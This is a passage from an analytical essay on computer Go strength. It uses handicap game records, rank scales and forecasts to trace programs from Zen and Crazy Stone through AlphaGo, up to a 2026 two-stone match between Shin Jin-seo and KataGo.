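| 12 June 2012 | Zen | Joanne Missingham 6p | 0 of 1 |
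| 13 June 2012 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 1 of 1 |
| 1 August 2012 | Crazy Stone | Catalin Taranu 5p | 1 of 2 |
| 17 November 2012 | Zen | Taiwanese professionals | 2 of 2 |
| 23 November 2012 | Zen | Yongil Ha 5p | 1 of 1 |
| 20 March 2013 | Zen, Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 1 of 2 |
| 21 March 2014 | Zen, Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 1 of 2 |
| 2015, Istanbul | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou 6p | 0 of 2 |
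| 2015, Taiwan | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p, Kai-Hsin Chang 5p, Li-Chun Yu 1p | 1 of 3 |

The programs won nine of the 17 games, so four stones was close to fair. One more game may belong in the table. In July 2013 Ping-Chiang Chou won at four and at five stones against programs from a group of four that included Zen, but the list does not show which program took which handicap.

The professionals in the table average a little over 8 dan on Wedd's scale. Subtracting 3½ puts the two programs just under 5 dan, below the 5½ that the win over Takemiya implied. The typical error due to chance in 17 games is a little over half a stone.

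The same games show no improvement after 2012. Programs won six of eight that year and three of nine from 2013 to 2015. If their strength had stayed the same, a drop at least that large would have occurred by chance about one time in nine, so the results don't establish that the programs got worse. But they do make it less likely that the programs gained a rank or two against professionals in that time.

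Chou Chun-Hsun's results allow a comparison of programs from different years against the same opponent. Chou usually beat the best programs at seven stones in 2009 and 2010, but lost to Zen at four stones in June 2012. By 2015 Chou had apparently caught up with Zen, beating it at four stones in Taiwan.

### Even games and server ranks

If later programs shared MoGo's apparent weakness in handicap games, they should look stronger in even games. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6-dan, played two best-of-five matches without a handicap on KGS, against Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015. Each player had an hour before overtime. Dickhut won both matches 3–1.

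Two wins in eight games is about the rate Wu and colleagues found for a program one stone too weak for its handicap. That puts Zen and Crazy Stone at about 5 dan, close to the estimate from their four-stone games, so the handicap does not seem to have made them look much weaker than they were.

Results in other even games from 2015 varied around the same level. Zen won two of three against Wen-Chih Chen, a Taiwanese 6-dan, but lost both games to Rita Pocsai, a 5-dan, in Budapest.

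KGS ranks are based on far more games and also show little progress after 2012. According to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), a forum thread, Zen's fastest account had won 62% of its 58 rated games at 6 dan by 16 March 2012. That account had only about 15 seconds a move, which suits programs, and Zen was 5 dan at slower speeds. Three years later, Power still gave Zen's rank as 5 or 6 dan. Wu and colleagues put the best programs at roughly 6 dan in 2015.

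The thread included a poll on how long a program would take to reach a steady 7 dan. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, two said between two and three years, and two said more than five. Nobody chose three to five years, but Zen first reached the rank in January 2016, nearly four years after the poll.

### Forecasts in 2014

Alan Levinovitz covered the 2014 cup and Densei-sen for *Wired* and asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he disliked making predictions (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014). Plaat recalls that experts in computer games generally expected programs to need at least that long to reach grandmaster level.

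Coulom's guess of ten years was moderate. A fair handicap of four stones against a 9p leaves a gap of 3½ ranks, so his guess implied that programs would gain about one rank every three years. They had improved much faster than that from 2008 to 2012 and had barely improved since. At Hearn's rate for hardware alone, closing the gap would have taken 14 years.

Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic, and noted that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had given a similar estimate in 2007. Hsu had expected success to come from the kind of search used in chess and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would contribute significantly. Some Go players doubted that programs would ever match professionals. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, said that people who understood professionals' true strength were "not so sure".

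One player in the KGS thread raised a technical doubt as well, finding it hard to imagine Monte Carlo tree search at a strong professional level. The player cited a famous move by the Japanese master Sakata and recalled that seeing its point required reading a sequence of 21 moves. Programs had already struggled with long, exact sequences in semeais.

In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) compared programs across nine board games, counting 9×9 Go as a separate game. Full-board Go was the only one in which the best programs still played at amateur level. They wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years, but believed that adding some Go knowledge to the random playouts would eventually produce a program as good as the human grandmasters, though they gave no date.

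A commenter on the blog that reprinted Levinovitz's interview asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own games. The commenter was curious how such a program would play but predicted that it "would not achieve state-of-the-art results". That December, Müller reported on new networks that could predict strong players' moves without search, and considered them very promising for improving Monte Carlo programs.

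## What the games implied about the gap, and how AlphaGo tested it

By September 2015, the four-stone games suggested that Zen and Crazy Stone were about three and a half stones weaker than the professionals they had played. With only 17 games, chance alone could easily make that estimate wrong by half a stone, and possibly by a whole one. Most of the other problems with the evidence bias the estimate in a particular direction.

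### Errors in both directions

The professionals in those games were not the best in the world. The list at computer-go.info gives individual results for 15 of the 17 games. The programs won four of seven games against 9-dan professionals and three of eight against lower-ranked ones, although on Wedd's scale the 9-dans should have been nearly a stone and a half stronger. Chance could explain this in so few games, but age probably contributed, since two of the 9-dans, Takemiya and Ishida, were in their sixties. The best active players could probably have given the programs more than four stones.

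Short time limits also made the gap look smaller. The Densei-sen allowed 30 minutes a player before overtime, and Yongil Ha's game in 2012 allowed only 30 seconds a move. According to *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, an essay on the website 361points, professionals estimate that they lose two to four points a game when they play fast, which is less than a third of a stone. Programs also play worse in fast games because they have time for fewer playouts, but the effect on them is apparently smaller, since Zen held a higher rank on KGS at fast speeds than at slow ones.

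Hardware had the opposite effect. In the notes to computer-go.info's graph, Wedd's example of weak hardware is a November 2014 event where programs ran on two-core laptops. Those games were on 9×9 boards, but hardware varied widely on the full board too, from Crazy Stone's eight cores in 2008 to MoGo's 800. Zen ran on at most 30 cores in the four-stone games for which the list gives its hardware. On Hearn's scale, 800 cores would have made it more than two stones stronger, but the real gain would have been smaller because each doubling tended to add less than the one before.

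Inconsistent ranks matter less. Wedd treats ranks from different countries and servers alike, which could shift a program's estimated rank by a stone or more in either direction, but the gap between two players can be measured in handicap stones without using ranks. Ranks matter when results against one professional are used to predict the handicap against another. *Thoughts on AlphaGo* puts the traditional difference between 1p and 9p in Japan at almost three stones, close to Wedd's 2⅔. It also places the programs about three stones below the weakest professionals, twice the distance the formula gives. That would put them nearly six stones below a 9p, which is hard to reconcile with the programs' four wins in seven games at four stones.

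Wedd assumed that a stone means the same at every level, which is more of a problem for forecasts than for estimates of the gap. Strong players waste less of a stone's value, so closing the gap by one stone may take more improvement near the top than lower down.

### Loose play and dynamic komi

The programs played loosely when they had a large lead, which made the gap look bigger than it was. Their search ignored the margin of victory, and a few points change the chance of winning much less when one side is far ahead. In a game on KGS, for example, Wu and colleagues' program put Black's chance of winning at 51% with a komi of 4½ points and 42% with 6½, a difference of nine percentage points. When Black was further ahead, at 75%, another two points for Black added only five percentage points.

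With four handicap stones, Black starts more than 40 points ahead, so a professional can win back a few points at a time before the losses noticeably change the program's choice of moves.

Petr Baudiš, who wrote the open-source program Pachi, proposed two ways of setting dynamic komi, the adjusted komi used in the search.

- The first uses the average score of the playouts. If Black is 40 points ahead on average, the search might add half of that, 20 points, to the komi. The fraction is larger early in the game and smaller near the end, when the program's estimates are more reliable.
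- The second uses the win rate. If Black wins more than, say, 50% of playouts, the komi rises by one point, and if Black wins less than 45%, it falls by one. The program can repeat this every thousand playouts.

Wu and colleagues tested their own newer version of dynamic komi in games with handicaps of one to four stones. It raised the stronger program's win rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points, and the fair handicap rose from two stones to nearly two and a half. However, the program using dynamic komi gave the stones and so started behind. Programs playing professionals started ahead, so the effect on them could be different.

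Loose play probably accounted for less than half a stone of the gap, because many programs already used dynamic komi, and Zen and Crazy Stone had played at about the same level in even games as in handicap games. The age of some opponents and the fast games may well have had a larger effect, making the gap look smaller than it was. A reasonable guess is that in 2015 Zen, on its usual hardware, was four to five stones weaker than the best active players.

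### Two extrapolations

The lowest winning handicap fell from nine stones to four in 3.6 years, about one stone every eight or nine months. A straight line through the first and last of those games reaches zero in early February 2015. From March 2012 to September 2015 the handicap did not fall at all, and a line through that period never reaches zero. Other choices of period give dates in between:

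| Period | Lowest winning handicap | Line reaches zero | AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 9 to 4 | February 2015 | 13 months late |
| December 2008 to March 2012 | 7 to 4 | July 2016 | 4 months early |
| February 2009 to March 2012 | 6 to 4 | spring 2018 | 2 years early |
| August 2008 to September 2015 | 9 to 4 | mid-2021 | 5 years early |
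| March 2012 to September 2015 | 4 to 4 | never | — |

Starting from MoGo's six-stone win instead of its nine-stone win, only six months later, moves the date by more than three years.

Records are a poor basis for a trend because one lucky game can set a record, which stands even if the program then loses every other game at that handicap. Records also depend on which handicaps organisers try. No professional on Wedd's list gave a program three stones before March 2015, so for three years the record could hardly have fallen below four. But the programs had not been winning more often at four stones either, so their progress had probably stalled. Forecasts of ten years or more, common in 2014, were reasonable for anyone who gave most weight to the latest games.

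### AlphaGo against Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, played five formal games against AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each side had an hour before overtime. AlphaGo won the first game by 2½ points and the other four by resignation. Fan won two of five informal games played at about 30 seconds a move. DeepMind announced the results on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in *Nature*.

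If the win rates found by Wu and colleagues apply, AlphaGo's overall score of eight wins in ten games would make it about a stone and a half stronger than Fan. On Wedd's scale that would be about 8 dan, level with a 6p. *Thoughts on AlphaGo* gives a similar estimate, 4p or 5p. Lee Sedol, who was to play the program in March, said he could give it one or two stones.

Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* quotes David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, calling the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who had compared programs across board games in 2014, still expected Lee to win.

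AlphaGo had also won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. Such a one-sided score is a poor measure of the size of the gap, so DeepMind had AlphaGo give its opponents four handicap stones. According to the *Nature* paper, AlphaGo won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

With a four-stone handicap, Crazy Stone and Zen had won about half their games against professionals. AlphaGo's win rates when giving them the same handicap suggest that Crazy Stone would have needed about five stones for an even chance against it, and Zen nearly six. If both programs were just under 5 dan, AlphaGo was above 9 dan. AlphaGo played the two programs on a single machine, and the version that played Fan Hui was even stronger.

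That does not fit well with Fan's two wins. The mismatch may be partly because the programs had only five seconds a move, whereas Crazy Stone had used 25 against Ishida. Zen and Crazy Stone may also have played loosely with their lead. According to *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, DeepMind warned that handicaps between two versions of AlphaGo overstate the difference in human terms, because the version with the extra stones plays slackly at first. Even so, the results give no reason to think that the older programs were closer to professional level than the four-stone games suggested.

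### What the neural networks added

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but added two kinds of neural network, which Wu and colleagues describe. A policy network suggests moves, so the search can concentrate on a few. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions and moves from KGS until it predicted the player's move 57% of the time, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position directly. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a playout.

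The policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, up from 11% before self-play training. The value network helped with a different weakness. A program that relies only on playouts can repeat the same error in thousands of them, as MoGo had in semeais.

AlphaGo also had far more hardware than Zen. It played Fan using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, graphics processors well suited to neural networks. (Wedd's list of games gives 48 GPUs, but DeepMind and the notes to Wedd's graph both give 176.) The single-machine results against Crazy Stone and Zen show that the extra hardware was not the main reason for the advance.

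### Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional who had dominated international Go for a decade, played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. Each side had two hours and three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. Fortune (2016) reported after the fourth game that Lee admitted he had underestimated the program.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee did not establish that it was stronger, because between equal players a given side would win at least four of five games nearly one time in five. *Thoughts on AlphaGo* recalls that many professionals thought Lee had lost by changing his style against an unfamiliar opponent. That explanation was hard to defend after the next version won 60 fast games in a row, mostly against top professionals, around the start of 2017. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 at long time limits.

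The program that beat Lee was also much stronger than the one that beat Fan five months earlier. It could give the older version a handicap of more than three stones, which *Thoughts on AlphaGo* converts to two stones in human terms. Even at two stones in five months, the improvement was more than three times as fast as the fall in the handicap from 2008 to 2012.

### Zen in 2016

Zen's games show how quickly another program could improve once neural networks had proved their worth. On 23 March 2016, eight days after Lee's last game, Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi with three stones in that year's Densei-sen. It was the first program other than AlphaGo to beat a professional with fewer than four. These are its games against ranked professionals that year:

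| Date | Professional | Stones | Zen's score | Level by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Atsushi Ida 8p | 4 | 1 of 1 | 5 dan |
| 23 March | Koichi Kobayashi 9p | 3 | 1 of 1 | between 6 and 7 dan |
| 7 June | Yoko Takemiya 6p | 2 | 1 of 1 | between 6 and 7 dan |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 2 | 0 of 1 | between 7 and 8 dan |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 3 | 1 of 1 | between 6 and 7 dan |
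| 26 July | Ping-Chiang Chou 6p | 2 | 1 of 1 | between 6 and 7 dan |
| 27 July | Cho Hye-Yeon 9p | 2 | 1 of 1 | between 7 and 8 dan |
| 23 August | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 2 | 0 of 1 | between 7 and 8 dan |
| November | Cho Chikun 9p | even game | 1 of 3 | 9 dan |
| Late 2016 | Yongil Ha 6p | even game | 1 of 1 | 8 dan |

Zen won three of its five two-stone games, so its fair handicap had fallen by about two stones after more than three years without clear progress. It also gave two stones to amateur 6-dans in July and won all three games. Other programs were behind Zen. Facebook's DarkForest lost three-stone games to Kobayashi and Andy Liu (1p). DarkForest and the Taiwanese program CGI won one of their combined five two-stone games against professionals. Crazy Stone lost an even game to Hajin Lee (3p).

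Zen may have made much of this progress without a value network. Wu and colleagues knew of no program that had used one in a public handicap game, and according to Wedd's list, Zen played without one on 23 August. A value network trained for a komi of 7½ points evaluates positions inaccurately under a different komi, which makes it awkward to use in handicap games.

Zen won one of three games against Cho Chikun, who had beaten Crazy Stone at three stones the year before. Zen ran on 44 cores and four GPUs, and each side had two hours. The result suggests that Zen was perhaps a stone weaker than Cho, though Cho was 60 and probably past his best. At the last Densei-sen, in March 2017, Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat Ryo Ichiriki, a 7-dan professional, in even games.

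### Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, July 2026

Programs soon became so strong that games without a handicap were again a poor measure of the gap, and handicaps returned, this time for the human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a leading open-source program, in a three-game match in Seoul.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. Shin then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½.

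Shin had other advantages besides the handicap stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a weak source because it is a machine-written news brief, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. That is far fewer processors than AlphaGo had in 2015, though each is much faster.

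Shin protected the lead much as MoGo had in Portland, by avoiding fights. In the second game, Shin chose an opening with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The plan nearly failed, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point.

Shin's two stones gave him an 18½-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). If he started each game with the same lead, KataGo recovered at least 18½ points in the first game, 14 in the second and seven in the third. That averages at least 13 points a game, or about a stone. Wedd's formula values a two-stone handicap at a stone and a half, so the two measures roughly agree, but with only three games the margin of error is more than a stone. Other professionals are probably further behind KataGo,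 since it had dominated its earlier two-stone games against them.

The match sets no upper limit on the distance between the best humans and perfect play, because KataGo would be stronger with more time and nobody knows how far it is from perfect. But the result casts doubt on some larger estimates. *Thoughts on AlphaGo* rated the version that beat Ke Jie as the equivalent of a 19-dan professional, more than three stones above a 9p. Programs kept improving, and an AlphaGo version revealed in October 2017 beat the Ke Jie version in 89 of 100 games (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). If the best programs had been three stones above top professionals in 2017, Shin should have struggled to win even once with two stones in 2026. Either that estimate was too high, the time limit weakened KataGo by a stone or more, or Shin is much stronger than the best players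 of 2017.
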